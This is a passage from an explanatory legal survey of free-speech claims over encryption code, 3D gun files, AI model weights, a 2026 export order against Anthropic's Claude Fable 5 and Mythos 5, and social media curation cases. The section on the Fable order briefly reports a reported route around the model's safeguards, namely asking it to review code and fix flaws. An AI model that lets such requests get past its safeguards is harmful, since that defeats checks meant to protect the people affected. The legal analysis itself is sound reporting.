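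A few changes of side do not prove bad faith, since someone can consistently think that choosing posts for a feed is expression and that paying a union fee is not. In 2025 the law professor David Schraub raised a harsher objection, which concerns the judges as well as the litigants. He argued that the *Coronado Coal* litigation of the 1920s is a better comparison than *Lochner*. In 1895 the Supreme Court had held that federal antitrust law did not reach a sugar-refining monopoly, because manufacturing was not commerce. Yet it later allowed a mining company to use the same law against a miners' union. "Coronado-ism" therefore refers to judges who drop a principle when it protects their opponents, rather than judges who block democratic laws on principle, as *Lochner* is taken to represent.

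Schraub pointed to university employees who lost their jobs over remarks about Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist whom a gunman killed in September 2025, and to legal immigrants who faced deportation for criticizing American foreign policy. He argued that an expansive First Amendment should at least protect these people, but few observers were confident that it would. This objection weakens the defenders' hope that strong protection for companies will also protect dissidents. It is also a problem for the critics, since a Court that applies its principles selectively might strike down economic regulation even if scholars persuaded it to weaken those principles.

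This dispute is about how judges behave, so rulings are better evidence than the conduct of officials and employers, which supplied most of Schraub's examples. The Supreme Court's record on technology laws is mixed. Its 2025 decision in *Paxton* to uphold Texas's age checks fits the theory. But a year earlier, in *Moody*, some conservative justices joined the majority in rejecting the reasoning that Texas and Florida offered for laws popular with conservatives.

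## Computer code and AI model weights as speech

People write computer code to make machines do things, but programmers also read it, teach with it and publish it so that others can check it. A lawyer can therefore describe a ban on distributing a program as censorship or as control over a tool. Two academics who sued in the 1990s persuaded appeals judges that the rules on their software raised a free-speech question. Apple, cryptocurrency developers and a distributor of gun designs later used the same argument, usually shortened to "code is speech". In 2026 critics of the government used it to attack an order against an AI company.

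### The encryption cases

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the US government feared that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide from its intelligence agencies, so it required a license to export the software. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, since foreigners could download it.

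Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption algorithm as a graduate student, sued because he could not publish its code without a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) retraces the panel's reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later case about gun designs. Cryptographers used source code, the text that programmers write and can read, to state their ideas precisely, test them and review one another's work, so the majority considered it expressive. The majority offered no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

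The majority also held that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, although the withdrawn opinion binds no court.

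Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

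The Ninth Circuit had examined how cryptographers used source code, but the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it can convey ideas. The court considered what a program does relevant only to whether the government may regulate it. It chose intermediate scrutiny for that question and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met that standard.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed how little protection a publisher of code might gain from a ruling that the First Amendment covers it. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools for defeating copy protection. Corley argued that the First Amendment protected his posting.

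The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reasoned that whether code is speech depends largely on whom the programmer is addressing. Under its reasoning, commands to a computer are never speech, and a program's communication with its ordinary users may or may not be. Code that one programmer shows to another is presumptively speech, even if it is object code, because a trained person can learn something from it. The court therefore accepted that the First Amendment covered Corley's posting.

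Corley still lost. The law applied to DeCSS only because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD. The judges held that this capacity is not speech, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. A government that wants to restrict software can write a similar rule, one that targets what the program does regardless of any ideas it conveys.

### From programmers to companies

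Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among free-software developers, describes in *Coding Freedom* (2013) how programmers adopted the free-speech argument. An essay that circulated in 1991 argued that programs should not be patentable because they are a kind of writing. The idea spread when programmers protested against the DeCSS lawsuits and the 2001 arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer accused of breaking the same copyright law. One protester rewrote DeCSS as a haiku of several hundred stanzas, raising the question for judges of when a poem becomes a device. The developers Coleman studied often had no lawyers and learned much of their law by debating software licenses with each other.

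Companies could make the hackers' argument too. In 2016 the FBI wanted to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections. Apple cited the encryption cases and objected that an order to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no appeals court ruled on the claim.

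Cryptocurrency developers have had less success with free-speech claims. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm over Tornado Cash, software that mixes users' funds to make them hard to trace. Storm argued that the prosecution punished him for publishing code. In 2024 the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss the charges, relying on *Corley*'s point that the functional capability of code is not speech. In 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but did not agree on the other charges.

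### Gun designs before the Third Circuit

Cody Wilson co-founded Defense Distributed, a Texas organization, in 2012 to put guns beyond the reach of regulators. In May 2013 it published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make without a serial number. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down. The department reasoned, as officials had in the encryption cases, that posting technical data on the open internet counted as exporting it.

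The organization sued in 2015. According to Dan von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the Fifth Circuit refused a preliminary injunction the next year without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would harm speech temporarily, but that nobody could recall them once they were on the internet. The government settled in 2018. A State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had advised settling because it expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

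In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a licensed or registered gun manufacturer, design files or similar code that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, sued over both the threat and the law.

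The parties spent much of the next eight years disputing where the case should be heard. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was wrong and ordered a request for the case's return, but the New Jersey court declined. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let New Jersey keep the case and unanimously upheld its dismissal. The plaintiffs' gun-rights claim failed because they had not identified anyone whom the law had stopped from printing a gun.

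Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is protected expression, an issue the Third Circuit had never decided. Judge Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but she held that courts cannot assume it does, because all code is functional and some is purely functional. Plaintiffs must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with sheet music because writing a program, unlike writing a score, can by itself make something happen. She also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make robbery speech. If the capacity to teach were enough to make something speech, laws against distributing ransomware would also be constitutionally suspect.

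Defense Distributed also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the prescription-data case, to argue that information is speech. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020), by its lawyer Josh Blackman, had made a similar argument. Krause replied that Justice Kennedy's remark about information was not part of the holding, which rested on Vermont's targeting of a marketing message. She thought gun files were closer to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

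Courts should instead look at the facts of each case, including:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it and with whom, for example one person with another or a person with a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

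Krause did not say how much weight each of these indicators carries or how many a plaintiff needs. She did not have to, because she found that Defense Distributed had alleged none of them.

One of two gaps in Defense Distributed's complaint was that it did not explain which files the law restricted. The company distributes many kinds of files, including plain-text notes about federal gun statutes, and New Jersey's law does not cover text files that cannot help program a printer. The judges could not rule out that some of the "files concerning" the Liberator were essays on its history.

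The complaint also did not explain what the restricted files expressed. The organization alleged that all of them had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but judges disregard such general assertions when deciding whether a lawsuit may go forward. The trial judge told the plaintiffs what was missing and invited them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to, so the dismissal is partly the result of their own strategy. The Third Circuit never decided whether a gun design can be speech.

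Wilson called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question", while New Jersey's acting attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, celebrated it, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described it as a mixed result for technology companies, which now have a better chance of protecting their code if they can persuade judges that it is expressive.

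### The petition to the Supreme Court

On April 10, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) raises the disputes over both venue and code. On code, the plaintiffs argue that the Third Circuit considered functionality at the wrong stage. *Junger* treats functionality as a possible justification for regulating speech, so the government has to defend its rule. Under the Third Circuit's approach, functionality can keep the First Amendment out of the case, so the government need not justify its rule.

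The plaintiffs compare code to threats and incitement. Both can cause harm, but courts do not classify them as non-speech for that reason, and ask what the government must prove before it may punish them. The plaintiffs also say that the new approach requires an expert's account of an unfamiliar technology before a lawsuit has properly started. They add that their files do not print anything automatically, since a user needs other software, equipment, materials and judgment.

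The timing argument is the plaintiffs' best one, because a plaintiff usually learns how the other side will characterize a technology only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. But Defense Distributed knew its own files better than anyone and had a second chance to describe them. Its claim that the appeals courts had agreed for 25 years is also too strong. The D.C. Circuit described such agreement in 2022, but the government had conceded in that case that the First Amendment covered the code, and *Corley* held that some communication through code is never speech.

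Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and denied another plaintiff temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the facts that approach requires.

In *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, No. 26-184, New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition. The Supreme Court's docket (2026) shows that the Court asked for an answer anyway on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice took some interest. New Jersey filed its brief on November 25. As of December 2, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

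### Whether model weights are speech

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. No appeals court has ruled on whether publishing weights is speech, so lawyers base their arguments on the cases about code.

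People who favor free-speech coverage point out that a weights file is information. A developer who posts one shows exactly what training produced, and other researchers can study the result, test the developer's claims and build on them. On this view the file is pure speech, like a table of measurements, and whatever a reader later does with it is a separate act. A ban on publication would then resemble the encryption rules challenged in *Bernstein*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have warned about using export controls against open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their concern overlaps with the political case for open source, on which the federal government has held a public consultation.

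Export law gives some support to the argument that model weights are speech, because it defines "technology" to include information, in tangible or intangible form, needed to develop or use a controlled item. A government lawyer who calls weights technology is therefore also calling them information. But under *Defense Distributed* that is not enough to show that weights are speech, because information can be part of a product, as it is in an aeronautical chart.

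The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. He reasoned that people load these billions of numbers into a computer to make it do something, rather than reading them to find out what a developer thinks. He allowed that First Amendment challenges to particular rules could still succeed, such as a challenge to a rule that singled out models for the opinions they produce.

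Opponents of coverage can also distinguish an algorithm from the weights it produces. Researchers choose an algorithm, can explain the choice to colleagues and can write it down as source code, but they leave an automatic process to adjust the individual weights over a huge number of steps rather than choosing them. A law could restrict the weights but not the algorithm, and the developer could still express every idea that went into the model. But science often depends on sharing results as well as methods. A researcher who cannot afford to repeat a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars can check the claims about it only by examining the model.

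### One weights file, with and without a paper

Suppose Congress bans publishing the weights of any model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and a company posts them anyway. *Junger* would help the company only if a court extended its reasoning about source code to a file that no programmer wrote or reads directly. *Corley* would help more, because the Second Circuit accepted that even object code can inform a trained reader. The government would answer that a researcher who probes a model is examining an object, like an engineer taking apart an engine, rather than reading a message from whoever built it.

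The company would do badly in the Third Circuit. The file is a long series of numbers meant for a machine, users interact with it by running it, and the instructions suggest that its purpose is functional. If the company merely alleged that weights have scientific value, it would repeat Defense Distributed's mistake.

Now suppose the company posts the same file with a paper that explains how it trained the model, reports a surprising weakness in the model's reasoning and invites others to look for the cause. The First Amendment covers the paper under any of these tests, but not necessarily the file. Congress banned only the weights, so the paper could still circulate without them, just as Junger could export his printed chapter.

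The paper does, however, give a judge useful facts by identifying the company's audience and the claim that the file is supposed to support. Cryptographers' use of code for testing and peer review persuaded the majority in *Bernstein*, and the Third Circuit's questions about purpose and audience support the same approach. A company with such a record could plausibly get past dismissal. Judges would also have to watch for papers that companies attach only for the lawsuit, so there is reason to check whether researchers really use the file as the company says.

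Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, a company challenging a ban on publishing them may lose. The ban depends on what the model can do, just as the copyright law in *Corley* depended on what the code could do, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have a strong interest in preventing computer break-ins. The company's best reply would be that the ban suppresses research without making anyone safer, because other published models can already do the same thing. A ban on models that criticize the government would instead face strict scrutiny, because it would target a message.

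Timing would also favor the government. In most speech cases, a plaintiff who will probably win gets a preliminary injunction almost automatically. But the Fifth Circuit's 2016 reasoning about gun files applies at least as well to model weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A judge who found the speech claim strong might still keep the weights offline until the lawsuit ends.

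### The order against Claude Fable 5

The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 concerned two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic let customers use them over the internet but had not published their weights. Mythos 5 was its strongest model for cybersecurity. Fable 5 was on general sale and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could access either model. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American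 ones at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. It said that the examples it had seen were minor and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls. The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was, and the government did not publish the evidence that would settle it.

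On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that the department had lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and that access would begin returning the next day. Miller (2026) also reported the decision in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

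Anthropic had the most to gain from a free-speech argument but made none in its statement, leaving that to others. It objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, which is close to licensing models before release.

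The legal weakness that lawyers noticed first was in Commerce's use of export rules, not in its treatment of speech. Commerce relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence that names particular countries, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model as receiving an export, although in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code. It cites Rozenshtein for the view that the weights are "the actual technology item itself".

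Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. But the rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The analogy suggests that a remote chance of copying a model is not enough to make access to it an export.

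Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Anthropic was not a party, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion also invoked a statute that bars certain sanctions on "informational materials", which Congress passed partly to protect the free exchange of ideas. With statutory arguments like these, a judge can protect access to information without deciding whether an AI model is speech.

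### The new claims and the reply to them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which backed the challenges to encryption controls in the 1990s, argued under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech" that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It said that people need such tools to express themselves and that officials can easily abuse export controls that lack clear standards. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

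The comparison with encryption is strongest on official discretion. Commerce acted by letter, against one company and without published criteria, which resembles the licensing that worried the majority in *Bernstein*. The comparison is weaker on what the government suppressed. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code they had written, while Anthropic was selling access to a service and did not intend to publish Fable's weights.

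EFF makes a stronger argument in a related dispute. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk." EFF argued that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public stand, and a court temporarily blocked it. The retaliation claim does not depend on whether code is speech, because Anthropic's statements about its policy are plainly speech.

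The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected other versions of the argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026). In one, the lawyer Preston Byrne argued that the user of a language model is "both speaker and listener", since the model produces text only in response to what the user types. Rules on how people use such models would then regulate their expression. This version gives the right to the user instead of the developer, and it depends on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

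Dean Ball, a policy writer, told supporters to move beyond the "code is speech" slogan and look for plaintiffs outside the AI companies whose cases would show that creating, distributing and using advanced models is expression. He thought success would still allow light regulation, because lawmakers could regulate the companies as organizations rather than the models. He conceded, however, that the First Amendment might rule out detailed requirements on how a model behaves.

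Mowshowitz agreed that code is speech but did not think this settled much, since "a lot of things that we regulate these days are speech". He argued that if courts forbade restrictions on everything as expressive as an AI model, much ordinary regulation would fall too. Justice Breyer had said roughly the same about furniture advertisements and credit scores in *Sorrell*, and the existing cases support the argument. For example, the court ordered Corley to take his program off his website even though the program was speech.

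Mowshowitz also doubted that a victory would leave people freer to use AI. He expected that a government unable to control what people do with a powerful model would try to stop them from getting it, or would stop companies from training it.

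## Search results, social media feeds and data as editorial choices

Unlike programmers who claim a right to publish their own code, search engines and social networks mostly show what other people wrote. Their lawyers therefore argue that choosing and ordering this material is itself expression, as it is when an editor lays out a front page. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in 2024 but left open how far it extends to feeds based only on what users click on.

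### From newspapers to search engines

In 1972, the *Miami Herald* published editorials against Pat Tornillo, the head of a Miami teachers' union who was running for the Florida legislature. He demanded that the paper print his replies, citing a 1913 state law that gave free space to any candidate whom a newspaper had attacked. His lawyers argued that a few owners now controlled the news and that readers would see other views only if the law required newspapers to print them.

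In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Florida's right-of-reply law. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out the argument about concentrated ownership at length, but thought that any remedy the government compelled would conflict with the First Amendment. Printing mandatory replies takes space and money, so editors might avoid controversy. Even if replies cost nothing, the law would still intrude on the choice of what to print, which Burger called "editorial control and judgment".

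The Court later gave similar protection to parade organizers and, more weakly, to cable operators. It denied that protection to a shopping mall that had to admit people handing out leaflets and to law schools that had to admit military recruiters, because the visitors did not change what the hosts themselves were saying. Lawyers for technology companies have argued that their clients are more like the newspaper than the mall.

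Google was early to claim that its search rankings were protected speech. Its PageRank score estimated a web page's importance from the links pointing to it. Search King, an Oklahoma company, arranged for advertisers to buy links on pages with high scores. Google lowered Search King's own score in 2002, and the company sued for interference with its contracts. Judge Vicki Miles-LaGrange dismissed the case in *Search King v. Google* (2003). Search King had argued that a patented formula must produce objective facts. She agreed that the calculation was objective, but held that the score was an opinion about a page's importance and could not be proved false. An earlier decision had protected a credit-rating agency's opinion of a school district's bonds on similar grounds. The protection applied even if Google had lowered the score deliberately to hurt Search King.

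By 2012 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Google ranked its own services above those of its rivals. Google commissioned a paper from Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar then at UCLA, and Donald Falk, a lawyer in private practice. They argued that a search engine selects and arranges material and decides what to display most prominently, as a newspaper does with wire stories. Automation does not remove the human choice, they said, because engineers write the ranking algorithms to carry out their own judgments about what users will find useful. They concluded that antitrust law could not force Google to rank rivals more favorably.

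The last step was the valuable one for Google but also the most doubtful, since courts had long applied antitrust law to newspapers and press agencies. Tim Wu, the critic of "First Amendment opportunism", objected in *The New York Times* that automated choices should not generally get full First Amendment protection. No court settled the matter. The commission dropped the search-ranking part of its investigation in January 2013 because it thought Google's changes had plausibly improved the product.

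In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers who supported democracy in China sued Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, under civil rights laws. They alleged that it kept their work out of its search results in the United States at the Chinese government's request. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, reasoning that a search engine that favors some political views over others is exercising the kind of editorial judgment that *Tornillo* protected. He saw a strong argument that the First Amendment shields search results from most regulation, but he did not need to decide that question because the plaintiffs themselves had accused Baidu of making a deliberate political choice.

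Single trial judges decided *Search King* and *Zhang* in private lawsuits, so neither ruling bound other courts or directly concerned a regulator. *Zhang* also rested on an alleged editorial line, which is harder for a search engine to claim when it demotes a competitor's shopping site to earn more money.

### Clearview AI and the right to analyze data

Clearview AI claimed more broadly that collecting and analyzing information is also speech. The company copied billions of photographs from public websites and used software to measure the faces in them. It then sold police a service that compares a new photograph with the resulting "faceprints". A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting such biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in a Chicago court in 2020.

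Clearview hired Floyd Abrams, who had worked on the Pentagon Papers case. The company argued that the photographs were already public, that it analyzed them much as a search engine analyzes web pages, and that creating and sharing information is speech, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Clearview's activity combined speech with conduct, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the Illinois law did not depend on any message, and found that the law passed. She rejected the idea that anyone may do anything with a picture once it is public. When Clearview objected that it could not seek consent from strangers, she answered that it had caused this problem itself by making billions of faceprints without considering whether every state allowed it.

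The Illinois law left Clearview free to collect the photographs themselves, which helped the judge treat it as a limited rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had similarly told the court that the First Amendment covered faceprinting but that the law was still constitutional. No appeals court reviewed the ruling because Clearview settled in May 2022, agreeing to stop giving most private companies in the country access to its database.

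### Moody v. NetChoice

The Florida and Texas laws of 2021, which Republican officials presented as a defense of conservative users, led courts to consider whether *Tornillo* applied to social media. Florida's law prohibited large platforms from banning candidates for office, restricted how they ranked posts by or about candidates, and protected "journalistic enterprises" from removal. It also required platforms to apply their standards consistently, explain their decisions and let users opt out of ranking. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Moody* (2021), Judge Robert Hinkle of the Northern District of Florida blocked most of the law and noted that it exempted any provider that shared an owner with a large Florida theme park. The Texas law prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

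NetChoice and a second trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law blocked. In *11th Circuit's Ruling to Uphold Injunction Against Florida's Social Media Law* (2022), EFF welcomed the decision for treating platforms as private editors and credited *Tornillo* in a heading. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law that September.

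On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both appeals decisions. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion drew three principles from *Tornillo* and the cases that followed it. The First Amendment protects people who compile others' speech when the government makes them include messages they would rather leave out. They keep that protection even if they accept nearly everything. And the government cannot justify such a rule by saying that it wants a better balance of views, or its own idea of what Kagan called "speech nirvana".

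She applied these principles to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Both companies remove or demote posts under written standards, and she held that they make expressive choices when they use those standards to build a feed. Texas wanted a different mix of messages, and she thought this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny. In a footnote, she set aside feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards.

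Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but explained in a concurrence why such feeds might be treated differently. In her view, a company makes a protected choice when its staff decide to remove posts supporting a cause, and probably still does when they write an algorithm to find those posts. But an algorithm that shows each user whatever that user seems to like may not express any idea of the company's. And if the owners told an AI system to remove "hateful" content and left it to decide what was hateful, she suggested, it might be hard to say that a person with constitutional rights had made the choice. Barrett left these questions open, and they also bear on the separate argument over whether an AI system's own output is speech. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, dismissed the majority's discussion of feeds as nonbinding.

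The trade groups did not win outright, because they had brought facial challenges and argued almost entirely about the main feeds of the largest platforms. The laws might also cover direct messages, email, customer reviews on a marketplace such as Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. A company that delivers private messages may exercise no editorial judgment over them, so a rule against blocking them by viewpoint might be valid. The majority told the lower courts to determine everything the laws covered and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones.

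The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC; NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton* summarizes the result more simply, as a holding that the government may not control platforms' editorial judgments about their main feeds. That summary reflects Kagan's reasoning but leaves out the footnote and the reason the Court sent the cases back.

### The Florida case after the Supreme Court

Judge Hinkle ruled again on June 18, 2026, in the Northern District of Florida's *NetChoice, LLC v. Uthmeier* (2026). Florida argued that the First Amendment did not apply because algorithms chose posts to keep users on the site, without human involvement. Hinkle disagreed because people adopt the standards, build them into the algorithms and keep a great deal of material off the platforms. The evidence showed that standards played a significant part in the feeds of all six platforms in the trade groups' motion,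 and Kagan had required only that editorial judgments influence a feed, not that they fully determine it. He concluded that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", in which editorial rules and behavioral predictions both shape what users see.

He treated Barrett's question as one about how much protection the First Amendment gives a feed, rather than whether it covers the feed at all. A judge should first accept that such a feed is covered, then consider how the algorithm works when deciding whether the state's reasons for regulating it are good enough. On this approach, a platform that mainly shows people whatever will hold their attention "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be invalid for a newspaper. This did not help Florida, because its whole defense was that the First Amendment did not apply.

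Hinkle still refused to rule for the trade groups without a trial. The evidence was fuller than in 2021, but it did not settle whether the law's invalid applications outweighed its valid ones. The groups had added what they called an as-applied claim, but it covered every member's website whenever the site curated other people's posts, so Hinkle treated it as partly facial, with much the same burden. Another provision forbids platforms to place posts by or about candidates "ahead of, below" or more or less prominently than others. Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible", since every post in a feed is above or below another, but he left that issue for trial too because the witnesses would be the same. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court in its headline for the need for a trial.

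According to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*, Hinkle had set the trial for September 8, 2026. The law's main provisions have been blocked since 2021. The facial-challenge rule has therefore prolonged the case and added to the platforms' legal fees, but it has not yet forced them to obey the law.

### Trade-association lawsuits as a method

NetChoice describes itself as an association of online businesses that promotes free speech and free enterprise on the internet. The Sixth Circuit's list of its members includes Meta, TikTok and X, but also Amazon, Airbnb, eBay, Google, Lyft, PayPal and the driverless-car company Waymo. An association can sue on its members' behalf, so Meta or Google can challenge a state's child-safety law through NetChoice without becoming a named plaintiff. NetChoice set up a litigation center in March 2023.

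The Ohio case shows how the method works. Ohio's parental-consent law was due to take effect on January 15, 2024. NetChoice sued on January 5 and asked the same day for an emergency order, which the trial judge granted. The two sides then agreed to skip discovery, when each can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The judge therefore decided the case on written statements and published research, without internal company records on how the platforms affect teenagers. He blocked the law permanently in April 2025.

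One of NetChoice's statements came from a co-owner of Dreamwidth, a blogging site that uses no algorithm to predict what its readers want. A member like Dreamwidth is a more sympathetic witness than Meta but has a weaker claim to be an editor. According to the lead opinion on appeal, a site that neither chooses nor arranges what it displays may not be expressing anything.

NetChoice's lawsuits have usually succeeded at first. LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (2024) counted ten suits and nine temporary injunctions by September 2024. NetChoice (2025) reported ten new cases and four permanent injunctions in 2025. Three, in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana, concerned minors' access to social media. The fourth blocked a Maryland rule that barred companies from telling customers that a new advertising tax had raised their prices. Judges also issued preliminary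 injunctions that year against laws in Georgia, Colorado and California, including the California children's code whose risk reports were at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

The record on appeal is less favorable:

| Law | Trial court | On appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, content moderation | Injunction, June 2021 | Mostly upheld, 2022; Supreme Court set that ruling aside, 2024; injunction still in force |
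| California, personalized feeds | Mostly refused, December 2024 | Ban on showing "like" counts blocked, rest allowed, 2025 |
| Mississippi, age checks and parental consent | Injunction, 2025 | Suspended, 2025; Supreme Court declined to step in |
| Florida, accounts for children | Injunction, June 2025 | Suspended, November 2025; overturned, October 2026 |
| Ohio, parental consent | Permanent injunction, April 2025 | Reversed, June 2026, but law still on hold |
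| Georgia, parental consent | Injunction, 2025 | Challenge rejected, October 2026 |
| Texas, duties to shield minors | Partial injunction, 2024 | Main part upheld, July 2026 |
| Tennessee, parental consent | Refused, June 2025 | Refusal set aside, August 2026 |
| Virginia, one-hour limit | Injunction, February 2026 | Appeals court refused to lift it, August 2026 |

The states have largely prevailed in five of these appeals and NetChoice in three, while the older Florida case remains unresolved. NetChoice's tallies go out of date quickly. For example, its review of 2025 counted Ohio among its "decisive victories" about six months before the reversal.

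A law can stay suspended even after its challenger loses in court. On August 17, 2026, the Sixth Circuit agreed to hold back its Ohio ruling while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to review it. By then the state had been waiting more than two and a half years to enforce the law. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that the group had previewed its petition in a filing. NetChoice also keeps bringing new cases, and in November it sued New York over warning labels on social media, as *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced.

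### Whether judges are becoming less receptive

The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025 encouraged defenders of age and consent laws. The Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the material was sexual content harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it. He considered the burden on adults incidental because they have no right to avoid the check. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material, though she thought Texas might satisfy it.

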